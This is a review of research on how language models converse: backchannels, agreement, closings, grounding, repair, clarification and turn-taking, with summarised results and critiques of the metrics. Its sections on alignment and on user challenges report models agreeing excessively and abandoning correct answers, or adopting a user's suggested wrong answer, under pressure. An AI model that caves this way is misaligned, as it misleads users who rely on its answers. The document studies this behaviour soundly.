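The human transcripts are also unusual. Complete openings are rare in them, and Mayor and colleagues found only 52, partly by searching for words such as "hello", which must have raised the share of human openings with a greeting (92%). The callers also all worked for Texas Instruments, and some discovered that they already knew each other, whereas no prompt gave the models a shared past.

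### Signs of listening

"Oh" usually signals that a speaker has just learned something, while "uh-huh" is a typical backchannel. The table shows how often these words and "okay" occurred per 100 words in the main part of the calls, and the average turn length. The rates are calculated from the differences Mayor and colleagues report between each set and the human calls.

| Calls by | Words per turn | "Oh" | "Okay" | "Uh-huh" |
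|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14.0 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 1.03 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 52.7 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4, told to use the words | 56.4 | 1.19 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Claude, not told | 83.6 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Claude, told | 78.3 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Vicuna, told | 16.7 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Wayfarer, told | 19.1 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Part of the gap in "uh-huh" comes from counting by words. A hundred words of human talk contain about seven turns, while a hundred words of Claude's conversations contain barely more than one, so a listener has fewer chances to say it. People said "uh-huh" about once every seven turns, and Claude, when told to, about once every nine.

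The instruction brought back "uh-huh", but Claude used it differently from the people in the human calls. In the human calls it often stood alone, while in the models' calls it was often the first word of a full turn. A speaker who says "uh-huh" and then talks for eighty words is taking the floor, not letting the other person continue.

The same happened with "oh". People used it in about one turn in twelve, while GPT-4 used it in about two in three when told to. Mayor and colleagues report that Claude began 77% of its turns with "oh" when asked to use it, although the rate in the table implies closer to half. At either rate, "oh" appears too often to keep its meaning as a signal of new information. The models used "okay" mostly as an adjective, as in "that's perfectly okay".

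### Speakers who grow alike

People in conversation pick up each other's words and constructions, which linguists call *alignment*. Mayor and colleagues measured alignment between neighbouring turns by shared words, shared grammatical patterns and closeness of meaning. They compared the first five pairs of turns after the topic's introduction with the next five.

In the human calls, closeness of meaning fell from 0.57 to 0.55 and shared grammar from 0.16 to 0.14. In the four sets by GPT-4 and Claude, closeness of meaning started between 0.78 and 0.84 and rose by 0.02 or 0.03. Shared grammar in those sets started between 0.28 and 0.36 and rose by 0.03 to 0.05. Word overlap differed less, and rose only in GPT-4's first set. Vicuna and Wayfarer stayed close to the human figures for meaning and grammar.

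The human decline is slight, but the models' calls show a clear increase. Mayor and colleagues attribute the increase to an exaggerated preference for agreement. In GPT-4's first set, 24% of turns opened with "absolutely", and another 7.5% used "I couldn't agree more". All the models also asked more questions than people did, often in the same form.

Turn length is probably another cause. Two eighty-word turns on one topic can overlap far more than two fourteen-word turns, and the two models with human-like turn lengths also had human-like alignment. The software also dropped turns of fewer than three words before measuring, so a human listener's "uh-huh" didn't count. Comparing turns of equal length would show how much of the excess comes from agreement.

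### What readers noticed

To test whether any of this matters to readers, Mayor and colleagues showed 741 people four-turn excerpts and asked whether humans or bots had produced them. The judges labeled 44% of the human excerpts and 38% of the models' excerpts as human, a difference that chance could explain. They labeled the openings of real conversations as human only 29% of the time.

Excerpts of at least 400 words were easier to judge. The 340 judges, who could earn a pound for a right answer, thought the real calls were human 64% of the time and the models' calls were human 29% of the time. Many signs that a model wrote a call, such as a run of turns that all begin with "oh", appear only over a longer stretch.

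The models that came closest to people on turn length and alignment were the least convincing. Judges took Vicuna's long excerpts for human 18% of the time and Wayfarer's 16%. Claude's turns averaged 84 words in the set written without instructions about "oh" and "uh-huh", yet judges took its long excerpts for human 48% of the time. With those instructions, the figure fell to 24%. Each set supplied only about five long excerpts, so one or two strange conversations could have changed these percentages substantially. Still, readers evidently rely mainly on features other than the ones the researchers counted.

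### Meetings that run too smoothly

People in conversation also often dodge questions, wander off topic and talk over one another. Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, argue that simulated conversations should contain such behaviour about as often as real ones. Their test, CoCoEval, uses 300 excerpts from real business, academic and government meetings and public debates. A model receives a description of the participants, a summary of the conversation so far and the last 30 turns, then writes the next 30 turns for all the participants.

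They tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4, which are newer than the models in the telephone study but which OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced. A further language model, o4-mini, rated each continuation from 1 to 10 for consistency and for collaborativeness. Some models received a plain request for human-like conversation. Others also received a list of ten kinds of troublesome behaviour, with the instruction to include them about as often as they occurred in the preceding turns. The researchers also *fine-tuned* GPT-4.1, that is, trained it further, on 1,450 real continuations. In each cell, consistency comes first:

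| Writer | One turn per request | Thirty turns per request |
|---|---|---|
| People (for comparison) | 5.2 / 5.7 | |
| GPT-4.1, plain | 8.2 / 8.6 | 9.5 / 9.7 |
| GPT-5.1, plain | 9.2 / 9.2 | 9.8 / 9.9 |
| Claude Opus 4, plain | 9.8 / 9.9 | not run |
| GPT-4.1, with the list | 1.3 / 1.3 | 9.3 / 9.4 |
| GPT-5.1, with the list | 4.6 / 4.5 | 9.3 / 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4, with the list | 1.5 / 1.4 | not run |
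| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 5.3 / 5.7 | 6.3 / 6.7 |

With a plain prompt, all three models wrote meetings far more orderly than real ones. GPT-4.1 and Opus 4 wrote nearly chaotic ones when asked to match the human level of trouble one turn at a time. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 barely followed the list when asked for all thirty turns at once.

The results may differ so much between the two procedures because frequency is a property of the whole conversation. A model that writes one turn at a time is given the list thirty times, and may include something from it each time. When a model writes all thirty turns in a single request, the list is one instruction among many, and the model's tendency to write an orderly meeting outweighs it. In the telephone study, the procedure varied together with the model. CoCoEval changed the procedure while keeping the model the same and found a large effect, so comparing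 results from the two procedures doesn't isolate the effect of the model.

### Equal scores, different conversations

The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 looks like a success by overall rating. When it wrote one turn per request, it scored 5.3 and 5.7, almost equal to the human 5.2 and 5.7. Kamoi and colleagues also had o4-mini mark each turn for the ten behaviours. The first three columns of figures show the average number of marks per thirty turns, with the models writing one turn per request. The last column shows the ratio of turns marked by o4-mini to turns marked by five human annotators on a shared sample, so 2 would mean that o4-mini marked twice as many.

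| Behaviour | People | GPT-4.1, plain | GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | o4-mini's count ÷ annotators' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting oneself | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.7 |
| Factual error | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.8 |
| Misunderstanding | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 1.3 |
| Redundant information | 0.38 | 1.46 | 2.44 | 1.2 |
| Repetition | 0.71 | 1.07 | 3.76 | 1.3 |
| Persistent disagreement | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.5 |
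| Interruption | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.4 |
| Off topic | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 1.3 |
| Evasive answer | 1.24 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 2.3 |
| Unclear intent | 1.35 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 4.3 |

Repetition and redundancy account for 72% of the marks against the fine-tuned model and 20% of those against people. In one business meeting the model wrote, the participants say in turn that this is exactly right, that it makes sense, and that it's right, all right and okay, and two of them each agree twice. A real meeting might lose points because someone dodged a question and a colleague changed the subject. Both stretches can be rated 5 even though they share almost no pairs of consecutive acts.

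An overall rating can't distinguish them because it reduces thirty turns to one number, and very different faults can lower that number equally. The scores for GPT-5.1 with the list, 4.6 and 4.5, have the same problem. They are not far below the human scores, but in one of the model's academic meetings the students repeatedly misread the professor's proposal, and the professor says no each time.

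Marking each turn reveals both cases. But like any count of single acts, it doesn't capture their order or show whether anyone repaired a misunderstanding.

The human figures also need careful interpretation. Before the comparison, o4-mini cleaned the transcripts of the business and academic meetings, removing fillers, needless repetitions and broken-off sentences. This surely lowered the human figure for repetition, and it probably explains why those meetings contain no interruptions, while one of the debate collections averages 1.8. Some "unclear" turns may also have been clear to people who could see what the speaker was pointing at.

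The judge, o4-mini, agreed with the annotators much more on some measures than on others. On the overall ratings, its rankings correlated with theirs at 0.55 for consistency and 0.59 for collaborativeness, higher than the annotators' agreement with each other (0.52 and 0.44). On single behaviours, the correlation ranged from 0.67 for interruptions and unclear intent down to 0.04 for self-contradiction. The annotators hardly agreed on what counts as a misunderstanding. The counts also depend heavily on which model is the judge. Where annotators marked about 18 repetitions, o4-mini marked 23, Claude Opus 4 marked 72 and GPT-5.1 in its faster mode marked 91.

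The two most common faults in the human column, evasive answers and unclear intent, are also the two that the judge, o4-mini, overcounts most, so human meetings probably have fewer of them than the table suggests. They still differ from plain GPT-4.1's meetings, where o4-mini found no such turns despite its tendency to overcount. The fine-tuned model's rate of repetition is five times the human rate. The overcount of about a quarter is too small to explain that gap, unless o4-mini judges model text differently.

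Kamoi and colleagues found a similar pattern when GPT-4.1 played the user in 25 long chats with an assistant. The simulated users persisted in disagreement 0.20 times per continuation, compared with 0.92 for real users, but repeated themselves more than twice as often.

### Coming to an end

Two people ending a telephone call have to agree that neither has more to say, without seeming eager to leave. They commonly do this by exchanging "okay"s before saying goodbye. Mayor and colleagues found "okay" or "all right" in 83% of human closings and in almost none of the models' closings.

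The models did produce farewells. They expressed pleasure at the conversation about as often as people did, though much more effusively, and some said "goodbye" or offered good wishes as often as people. A person might say "talk to you soon" as a courtesy, but the models' speakers often went on to make an appointment. The models' turns also stayed long in the closing, with Claude's averaging about 55 words, compared with five and a half for people.

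With the basic prompt, GPT-4 closed only 136 of its 193 usable calls within the 50 turns allowed, perhaps partly because it was instructed not to finish early. It closed all of them when the prompt also asked for a polite close. In CoCoEval, GPT-4.1 could instead move too quickly toward an ending, at least when it wrote thirty turns at once. In one example from Kamoi and colleagues, it takes a business meeting through several topics and wraps it up, while the real participants made much less progress in the same number of turns.

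The decision to stop is easier to study on its own. In *Real or Robotic?*, Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave models a user's first message to a chatbot and the chatbot's reply, both from WildChat, and asked them to write the user's next message or say that the user wouldn't write one. In the main sample of 2,000 conversations, 62% of the real users had left at that point. The nine models wrote another message between 87.1% and 98.6% of the time.

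Ivey and colleagues scored the decision by F1, here on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulators scored between 0.02 and 0.21, human annotators doing the same task 0.60, and a coin toss 0.55. A score below a coin toss suggests that the models were systematically wrong, but the arithmetic points to a simpler fault. If a simulator ends a share $q$ of conversations at random, then 62% of its endings will be correct and it will catch a share $q$ of the real ones, so

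$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.62 \times q}{0.62 + q}.$$

Command-R, the simulator that stopped most often, stopped in 12.9% of cases. The formula gives 0.21 for that rate, which is exactly Command-R's score. The models stopped too rarely, and their stops had no visible connection with when the real user left. In Ivey and colleagues' own comparison, most simulators also ended conversations about equally often whether or not the user had really left.

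F1 is a weak guide here. By the same formula, a program that always stopped would score 0.77 and beat the human annotators, who had some ability to tell the two cases apart. The task was hard even for them, because people leave a chat for reasons that don't appear in the text.

Prompting helped little. Across the 46 prompts, only explicitly offering silence as an option made a difference, and prompts that did so still averaged about 0.11. Longer conversations, up to the eleventh turn, didn't help either, and simulators in Chinese and Russian also fell below chance.

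Most of the nine models date from 2024, but two somewhat newer ones, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 0.15 and 0.20. Three base models each scored higher than their instruction-tuned versions, but the margins of error were too wide to be sure the difference is real. The result is consistent with that of UserLM-8b, which learned where to stop from real users' turns. The ability to end a conversation at the right point seems to depend on training data in which people do so.

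### When neither speaker can leave

If a model seldom ends a conversation, two models talking to each other may continue until the software stops them. Ko and Geiping (2026) studied such conversations in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*. They had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics, such as school uniforms and the death penalty, for 20 turns, with one model arguing for and the other against. The models were mostly small or fast versions from 2025 and 2026, among them GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Grok 4.1. Models debated copies of themselves as well as other models.

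Debates between copies started out alike and drifted towards a style typical of the model, whatever the topic. Ko and Geiping call these end states *attractors*, after the states that a physical system settles into. To show that the end states of different models are distinct, they turned each final turn into a point in a space of meanings and compared the distance between two models' points with the spread of one model's own. They take a ratio above one as a sign of separation, but the ratio can't fall below one. If $W_A$ and $W_B$ are the spreads of the two groups and $D$ is the distance between their centres, it works out as

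$$S = 1 + \frac{W_B + D^2}{W_A},$$

which equals 2 when the two groups coincide. The published figures do contain better evidence. For Grok and its nearest neighbour, Gemini, $D^2$ comes to about 0.10, where chance differences between 20 topics would give about 0.02. So the end states do differ on average, although individual debates overlap.

The kinds of turn also changed between the early and late parts of the debates. Another language model labelled each turn, and the table shows how the shares of three kinds changed. Expressive turns thank, praise or otherwise convey a feeling, and contact-keeping turns maintain the relationship without adding to the argument. The labels come from two schemes, so a turn can count in more than one column.

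| Model | Expressive | Contact-keeping | Rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 9% → 37% | 2% → 51% | 18% → 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 12% → 32% | 3% → 43% | 26% → 7% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 11% → 24% | 2% → 27% | 27% → 3% |
| Grok 4.1 | 12% → 11% | 3% → 11% | 26% → 16% |

In a debate about school uniforms, GPT-4o mini and Gemini ended by thanking each other and calling each other's commitment inspiring, in nearly the same words each time. Claude Haiku more often began to comment on the conversation itself, asking whether the two sides had really tested their agreement, and its partners started doing the same. Grok kept arguing. Ko and Geiping recount a more extreme case that Anthropic reported in 2025. In over 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4, the two moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols.

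Ko and Geiping had no human debates for comparison, so their study can't show how far people would drift under the same conditions. Those conditions were also unusual, because every debate ran for its full 20 turns and the prompt told each model to take the floor and give its opinion. People who reach agreement usually thank each other and end the conversation, but the models couldn't end it, so they had to keep replying to each other's thanks. Many of these loops may be ordinary closings that the fixed length prolonged. Claude Haiku's debates contained talk of ending the conversation, which fits this reading.

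Giving the models an option to leave might not be enough, since Ivey and colleagues' simulators rarely used theirs. Running the same debates with that option, and having people debate both with and without it, would separate the effect of the rules from that of the models.

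## Do models check understanding and repair misunderstandings as people do?

Two speakers can greet, answer and say goodbye in the usual human order and still misunderstand each other throughout. People guard against this by building *common ground*, the knowledge and assumptions they believe they share. One speaker says something, and the other shows whether they have understood it well enough for their purpose by saying "I see", asking about it, or giving a reply that fits. Once they have shown that they understand, both can rely on what was said. Linguists call utterances that establish or check shared understanding *grounding acts*.

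When speakers don't understand each other, they use *repair* to fix the problem. Suppose a client tells a counsellor, "I want to write to my sister before the hearing," but the counsellor doesn't know about any hearing. The counsellor initiates the repair by asking, "What hearing?", which identifies the source of the trouble. The client completes the repair by answering, "The one about the house, in May." The counsellor can then resume the conversation by saying, "So you still have time for a letter."

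Here the listener noticed the trouble, but sometimes a misunderstanding only comes to light in the reply. If the counsellor had imagined a hearing test and said "I hope it's nothing serious", the client would have had to say "No, I mean in court." *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß, 2026) reviews research showing that repair follows similar patterns in many languages and that people usually prefer speakers to fix their own trouble. A model can therefore go wrong by not checking when it should or by responding badly when the user starts a repair.

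### A model in the expert's place

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, made the first systematic count of how often models check understanding. They looked for three acts: clarification requests, which check what the other person meant; follow-up questions, which ask for more about something already understood; and acknowledgements, which they counted only when the message did nothing else. If "OK" sounds awkward in front of a question, the question is probably a clarification request.

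The researchers took 100 typed conversations from each of three corpora: emotional support, English lessons, and appeals for charity donations. For each turn by the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave GPT-3.5 the real conversation up to that point and a role-play instruction, such as to act as a therapist, and had it write its own version of the turn. GPT-4 then labelled each message with one main act. The table shows the percentage of messages with each act, and the last row is the sum of the unrounded percentages.

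| Act | Support: people | Support: GPT-3.5 | Lessons: people | Lessons: GPT-3.5 | Donations: people | Donations: GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up | 27.9 | 10.8 | 12.0 | 11.6 | 8.2 | 1.7 |
| Acknowledgement | 12.9 | 1.1 | 16.6 | 5.7 | 6.1 | 1.8 |
| Clarification | 3.1 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Any of these | 43.8 | 11.8 | 32.4 | 17.8 | 14.6 | 3.5 |

Shaikh and colleagues report an average gap of 77.5%. This is the mean of the reductions for the three acts, so rare clarification requests count as much as common follow-up questions. With all three acts counted together, GPT-3.5 produced 73% fewer grounding acts than people in emotional support and 76% fewer in the donation appeals. In the lessons the gap was 45%, and the model asked follow-up questions about as often as the teachers did.

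GPT-3.5 often used follow-ups, acknowledgements and clarifications in different places than people did. Shaikh and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which scores agreement from 0 for chance to 100 for perfect. In emotional support conversations, GPT-3.5 scored 12 against the real supporters for follow-ups, 3 for acknowledgements and 0 for clarifications. Humans compared with each other averaged about 37.5, which is a fairer target than 100.

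### What preference training changes

Developers usually train an assistant in two stages. They first have it imitate good answers, then apply *preference training*, in which it learns to favour whichever of two answers raters liked better. Shaikh and colleagues ran both stages on the open model Mistral 7B and repeated the emotional support test at ten points in each. The first stage had no clear effect on agreement with people. During the second, agreement fell for all three acts as training increased (correlations between −0.70 and −0.89). These results come from a single training run. The second stage also started from the version with the highest agreement, so part of any drop could be because that version had scored high by chance.

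They describe the result as a reduction in grounding acts, but their figures for Mistral show a slight increase. Before preference training, 32.6% of its messages contained one of the three acts, and afterwards 36.0% did. Follow-up questions fell from 20.0% to 16.0%, while bare acknowledgements rose from 12.1% to 19.1%, and Mistral placed the acts less as people do. In a second test, on versions of Llama 7B trained on human feedback, two methods of preference training lowered the rates of grounding acts by 7% and 12%, and lowered agreement with people on where to place them by 39% and 42.5%. In both tests, preference training harmed the placement of the acts more clearly than it reduced their number. Similarly, when models continued booking conversations, assistant training affected the placement of acts more consistently than their frequency.

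The cause may lie in the preference data. In the set used for Mistral, 13.8% of the preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. Someone rating a single reply can see that a question delays the answer, but not whether it would have led to a better one.

Prompting a model to use grounding acts had mixed effects. When Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to clarify, follow up and acknowledge, its follow-up questions rose from 10.8% of messages to 42.3%, far above the human rate of 27.9%. They conclude that prompting barely improves agreement with humans, which is true for acknowledgements and clarifications but not for follow-ups, where agreement rose from 12 to 26.

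### Who does the checking in real chats

GPT-3.5 played a human expert in that experiment. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) studied models working as assistants. It compared conversations from WildChat and Microsoft's Bing Chat with those in MultiWOZ, where a person plays the assistant. GPT-4o-mini labelled the conversations with reasonable but imperfect accuracy.

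Their best-known results are that models were three times less likely than their own users to start a clarification and sixteen times less likely to make a follow-up request. Users clarified in 6% of their turns and models in 2%. But the human assistants in MultiWOZ also clarified in 2% of their turns, so the threefold difference is not evidence that models clarify less than a person in the same role would.

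The follow-up figure is more reliable. Users naturally make more follow-up requests, such as "Can you make it longer?", than assistants do. But they made 1.7 times as many as the human assistants in MultiWOZ and 15.6 times as many as the models in the other two collections. Shaikh and colleagues caution that the tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but those differences probably don't explain the whole gap.

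Human and model assistants differed most in how often they gave more than the user had reasonably asked for, which models did in 45% of their turns and humans in 5%. The models also acknowledged too much, the opposite of the 2024 result. Differences in definition explain at least part of this discrepancy, since the later study also counted as acknowledgments openings such as "I can help you write a story" that are followed by a full answer.

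Users then did much of the repair, correcting the assistant in 18% of their turns with models, compared with 3% with human assistants. Among WildChat users with several sessions, 10.7% of sessions began with the user correcting or rephrasing a request from the previous half hour.

Early trouble also predicted later trouble. On WildChat, the chance that a user would correct or rephrase was 0.12 at the start and 0.30 straight after another such turn. On Bing Chat it rose from 0.08 to 0.32. One failure may cause the next, but hard requests could produce the same pattern. Suppose the model handles the request badly in 40% of conversations, which have a 30% chance of a correction at every turn, and the rest never need one. Then 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of conversations would have a correction at the first turn. Those would all be hard conversations, so the chance of a second correction would be 30%, even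 though the first did nothing to cause it. A model that asked questions early would help in either case, but only if the user could clear up the difficulty.

### Rifts

Shaikh and colleagues built a benchmark, Rifts, from 1,740 opening messages in WildChat. They trained a model to forecast how the user would continue, given only the opening message, and kept the messages for which its forecast was confident and correct. In the benchmark, the assistant should ask a clarifying question if the user went on to correct it or seek clarification, offer a follow-up if the user went on to build on the answer, and otherwise just answer.

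The published scores cover seven models up to early 2025, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all long since overtaken. They scored between 24% and 27%, below the 33% expected from choosing randomly among the three responses, because they almost never asked a question. Of the 578 test messages, 139 need only an answer, so a program that never asked anything would score 24%. The models were right on 96% of those 139 messages and on about 2% of the others.

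Some of the messages clearly need a clarifying question, such as a block of code with no instruction, but others are debatable. Rifts labels "What causes tailbone pain?" as needing one, though many people would answer with the usual causes. The forecaster also does poorly on ordinary messages. It ranked a message that would lead to a given kind of continuation above one that wouldn't about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Keeping only the messages it predicted confidently and correctly improves the labels but makes the benchmark depend on what this forecaster can detect.

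The same problem affects the best score, 54%, which Llama 3.1 8B reached when it was given a forecaster's predictions of which messages called for a question. The forecaster that chose the test messages was trained in the same way, though on different conversations, so some of the gain comes from agreement between the two forecasters.

Models can ask for missing information when told what to look for. *NC-Bench* (Moore, An and colleagues, 2026) gave six small open models and Claude Haiku 4.5 roles such as a car salesman, with a list of details to find out before recommending anything. When the customer left details out, the models responded acceptably in 78% to 93% of cases. The low Rifts scores therefore seem to reflect a failure to recognize when a request needs a question, more than an inability to ask one.

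### When the user starts the repair

Moore and colleagues also tested repairs that users begin. In everyday conversations, the models correctly explained a word or rephrased an answer in 75% to 95% of cases. But when the user asked them to repeat something, they did so correctly only 21% of the time across all the test sets. When they failed, it was usually because they rephrased it. This matters little in typed chat, where the user can scroll up, but a caller who has misheard an address needs to hear the same words again.

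Lachenmaier and colleagues studied a harder kind of repair, in which the user doubts the answer. They gave five models 2,511 solvable maths problems and 2,600 unsolvable ones. One unsolvable problem puts −6 crayons in each of 16 rows and asks for the total. A person would probably ask "Minus six?", but Claude Sonnet 4.5 multiplied the numbers and answered −96.

Each conversation had four turns: the problem, the model's answer, a challenge from the user, and the model's reply. The challenge was "Are you sure?", "Are you sure that this answer is correct?" (naming the answer), or "Shouldn't it be 36?" The third question was deliberately misleading, because 36 was not the answer to any of the problems.

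For unsolvable problems, a reply counted as right if it did not commit to a solution, even if it asked the user nothing. The third column is each model's share of wrong answers multiplied by the share of those answers that mentioned no problem, as judged by a simple classifier with 75% accuracy.

| Model | Unsolvable: right at first | Unsolvable: wrong, no problem mentioned | Unsolvable: right after a challenge | Solvable: right answers kept after a challenge |
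|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41% | 23% | 40% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 18% | 48% | 98% |
| Phi-4 | 45% | 32% | 44% | 97–100% |
| Mistral 7B | 40% | 32% | 45% | 63–92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B, distilled) | 18% | 38% | 54% | 57–69% |

All five models gave a wrong answer to more than half of the unsolvable problems, but they often pointed out what was wrong with the problem in the same response. The instruction to mark a final answer probably contributed to the wrong answers, since it encourages models to give a number.

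The models responded very differently to challenges. GPT-4o and Phi-4 mostly kept their answers, right or wrong. On solvable problems, DeepSeek's model corrected 62% to 70% of its wrong answers, depending on the challenge, but also abandoned 31% to 43% of its right ones. Claude was more selective, keeping nearly all its correct solutions and improving somewhat on the unsolvable problems.

When the user proposed a number by asking "Shouldn't it be 36?", Claude gave 36 as its answer to 1,127 unsolvable problems, or 43% of them, about 200 times as often as after the other two challenges. The question hardly increased how often GPT-4o answered 36. Lachenmaier and colleagues call Claude a second-guesser, a label that fits mainly when the problem has no right answer.

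No people took the same test, so the test measures how far users can rely on repair, but not how closely the models' reactions resemble people's. Students challenged by a teacher might also switch to 36, though a human partner would probably ask where the number came from.

### Agreements that don't hold

When a user and an assistant repair a misunderstanding, the user can usually judge whether the repair has worked, but two models working together have to judge this themselves. Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, had pairs of models play a game in which each player has private projects, such as turning three units of wood and two of stone into 50 points. The players exchange up to five messages each and then buy from a common stock at the same time. If their combined orders exceed the stock, both score nothing. Each game lasts four rounds.

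Yao and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash in every pairing, using only problems that each model had solved alone, in one attempt, when it could see everything. Even when they could talk, the pairs found the best joint plan in only 33% of rounds when their interests clashed strongly and 70% when their interests were compatible, compared with 7.5% and 40% without talking.

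Compatible games test understanding better, because a player whose interests clash with its partner's may miss the best joint plan by holding out for more points, even if it understands its partner. Yao and colleagues also let one pair, Qwen and GPT-5 mini, see each other's projects from the start. Misunderstandings about the partner's situation then fell from 37.5% of rounds to 1%, according to a language model that labelled the transcripts. But in compatible games, the share of rounds in which the pair found the best joint plan also fell slightly, from 69% to 64%.

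The players still had to agree on a plan and keep to it. Most problems had several equally good solutions, so two players could each choose a best plan and find that their plans conflicted. Some players reached an agreement and then broke it. In one recurring pattern, a player proposed a split, recalculated its purchases from scratch, and ordered something that contradicted its proposal. Showing the players each other's projects reduced the rate of abandoned agreements only from 14.8% to 13.8%.

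The pairs did repair obvious failures. They repeated the same purchases only 0.6% of the time after ordering too much, but 29% of the time after a round in which they scored points with room to improve. Yao and colleagues did not test human pairs, and they note that people also accept a good-enough first proposal to save effort.

### Is it better to ask or to answer?

Models' low rates of clarification can be seen as good service rather than a defect, because users get an answer at once. An assistant that asked questions before every task would be tiring to use. Users can often correct a wrong answer faster than they can answer a question, and sometimes they discover what they want only by seeing a first attempt. When they do answer questions, they may also reveal private information that the task doesn't need.

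The choice depends on the costs. Let $p$ be the chance that an immediate answer misses what the user wanted, $L$ the cost of such a miss, and $c$ the cost of answering a question. If the question would prevent the miss, it is worth asking when

$$pL > c.$$

On WildChat, 12% is a rough estimate of $p$ for an average request, although it leaves out users who gave up without complaining. At that rate, asking every time is worthwhile only if a misunderstanding is more than eight times as bad for the user as a question. A slightly wrong definition isn't that bad, but an agent spending an hour building the wrong program easily could be. An assistant can do better than always asking or never asking if it asks only when $p$ or $L$ is high. Rifts is an attempt to test this kind of selection.

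Data on outcomes give the objection only partial support. Corrections are much more frequent with models than with human assistants, which suggests that immediate answers often leave work for the user, though the tasks differed. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) reports that training a model to ask more specific questions improved both the questions and the finished work. Annotators favoured the trained model's questions by 42% and its final outlines by 28%. The other models in that comparison also asked questions, mostly generic ones about things like learning outcomes, so the result supports asking better questions but doesn't test whether asking is better than answering immediately. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) found that an assistant that learned to clarify with simulated users could then do so with real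 ones. It also argues that a question gives users a say in decisions that the assistant would otherwise make for them, a benefit that a rating of the final text can miss.

Newer benchmarks take into account the downside of asking questions. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) gives each simulated user a hidden intention and scores the whole dialogue by whether the model fulfils it, deducting points for extra turns and useless questions. *SCICONVBENCH* (2026) tests how models turn vague scientific requests into precise tasks. It scores separately whether the final specification is right and whether the dialogue settled the missing details. A model can get the specification right by a lucky guess, leaving the user with no way of knowing that there was anything to check.

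## Can models tell who should speak next, and when?

In a typed chat, the user ends their turn by pressing send, so the model never has to judge whether to speak. A model has to work out whose turn it is when it talks aloud, joins a group, or writes a script and must choose which speaker's name comes next.

### How people share the floor

Listeners mostly start speaking at points where the other person's words could be complete, which conversation analysts call *transition-relevance places*. The sentence "My sister has stopped speaking to me, and I don't know why" has one after "me" and another after "why". The listener may speak at either, but doesn't have to.

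Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson gave a short set of rules for what happens at these points. If the current speaker has selected someone, for example by naming them in a question, that person should speak. Otherwise anyone else may start, and the first to start gets the turn. If nobody does, the current speaker may go on, and the same rules apply at the next possible ending. People often need to work out whom the speaker has selected in a meeting of four, but rarely in a conversation between two.

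Listeners predict where a turn will end, largely from the words, rather than waiting for silence. *Using Semantic Uncertainty to Estimate Transition Relevance in Turn-taking* (Umair and de Ruiter, 2026) describes a 2006 experiment in which listeners still predicted endings accurately after researchers had flattened the speaker's pitch, but did worse when they heard the melody without recognizable words. In the 30 hours of conversation between pairs of voice actors recorded for *TurnBench* (Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues, 2026), listeners began their turns a median of 151 milliseconds before the speaker had finished, even with interruptions excluded.

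Overlap is therefore a normal part of changing speakers. It occurred in 64% of the changes in those recordings and 43% of those in the Switchboard telephone calls. Backchannels often overlap with the other speaker's turn too, so a system that hears someone while it is speaking has to work out whether that person wants to take a turn.

### Who speaks next in a meeting

*Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction* (Fukuda, Kano and colleagues, 2026) tested models on ten four-person meetings from the AMI corpus, in which people play members of a design team. After each utterance, a model had to say whom the speaker was addressing and who would speak next. The answer about the next speaker also showed whether the model expected a change of speaker. The next-speaker score covers only the points where the speaker did change.

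The text models read a transcript of the meeting so far, with the speakers' names. Gemini 2.5 Pro also received sound and video. For two of the meetings, twelve people did the same tasks while watching a video that paused after each utterance. The first two columns of scores give accuracy in percent, and the third gives F1 on a scale from 0 to 100. The baseline gives a fixed answer for the first two tasks and picks the next speaker at random.

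| Meetings | Predictor | Addressee | Change of speaker | Next speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten | Baseline | 47.6 | 63.7 | 25.0 |
| Ten | Trained classifier | 56.4 | 66.5 | 40.1 |
| Ten | Qwen3-14B, text | 52.3 | 66.4 | 51.1 |
| Ten | Gemini, text, sound and video | 55.7 | 68.3 | 47.7 |
| Two | Baseline | 28.4 | 64.6 | 25.0 |
| Two | People | 66.6 | 75.0 | 60.1 |
| Two | Gemini, text, sound and video | 61.4 | 69.8 | 57.7 |
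| Two | Gemini, text only | 59.6 | 69.5 | 64.8 |

The language models were clearly better than the trained classifier at predicting the next speaker, and Qwen3-14B also beat the human viewers on the two meetings they watched. On the other two tasks, people did better than both models.

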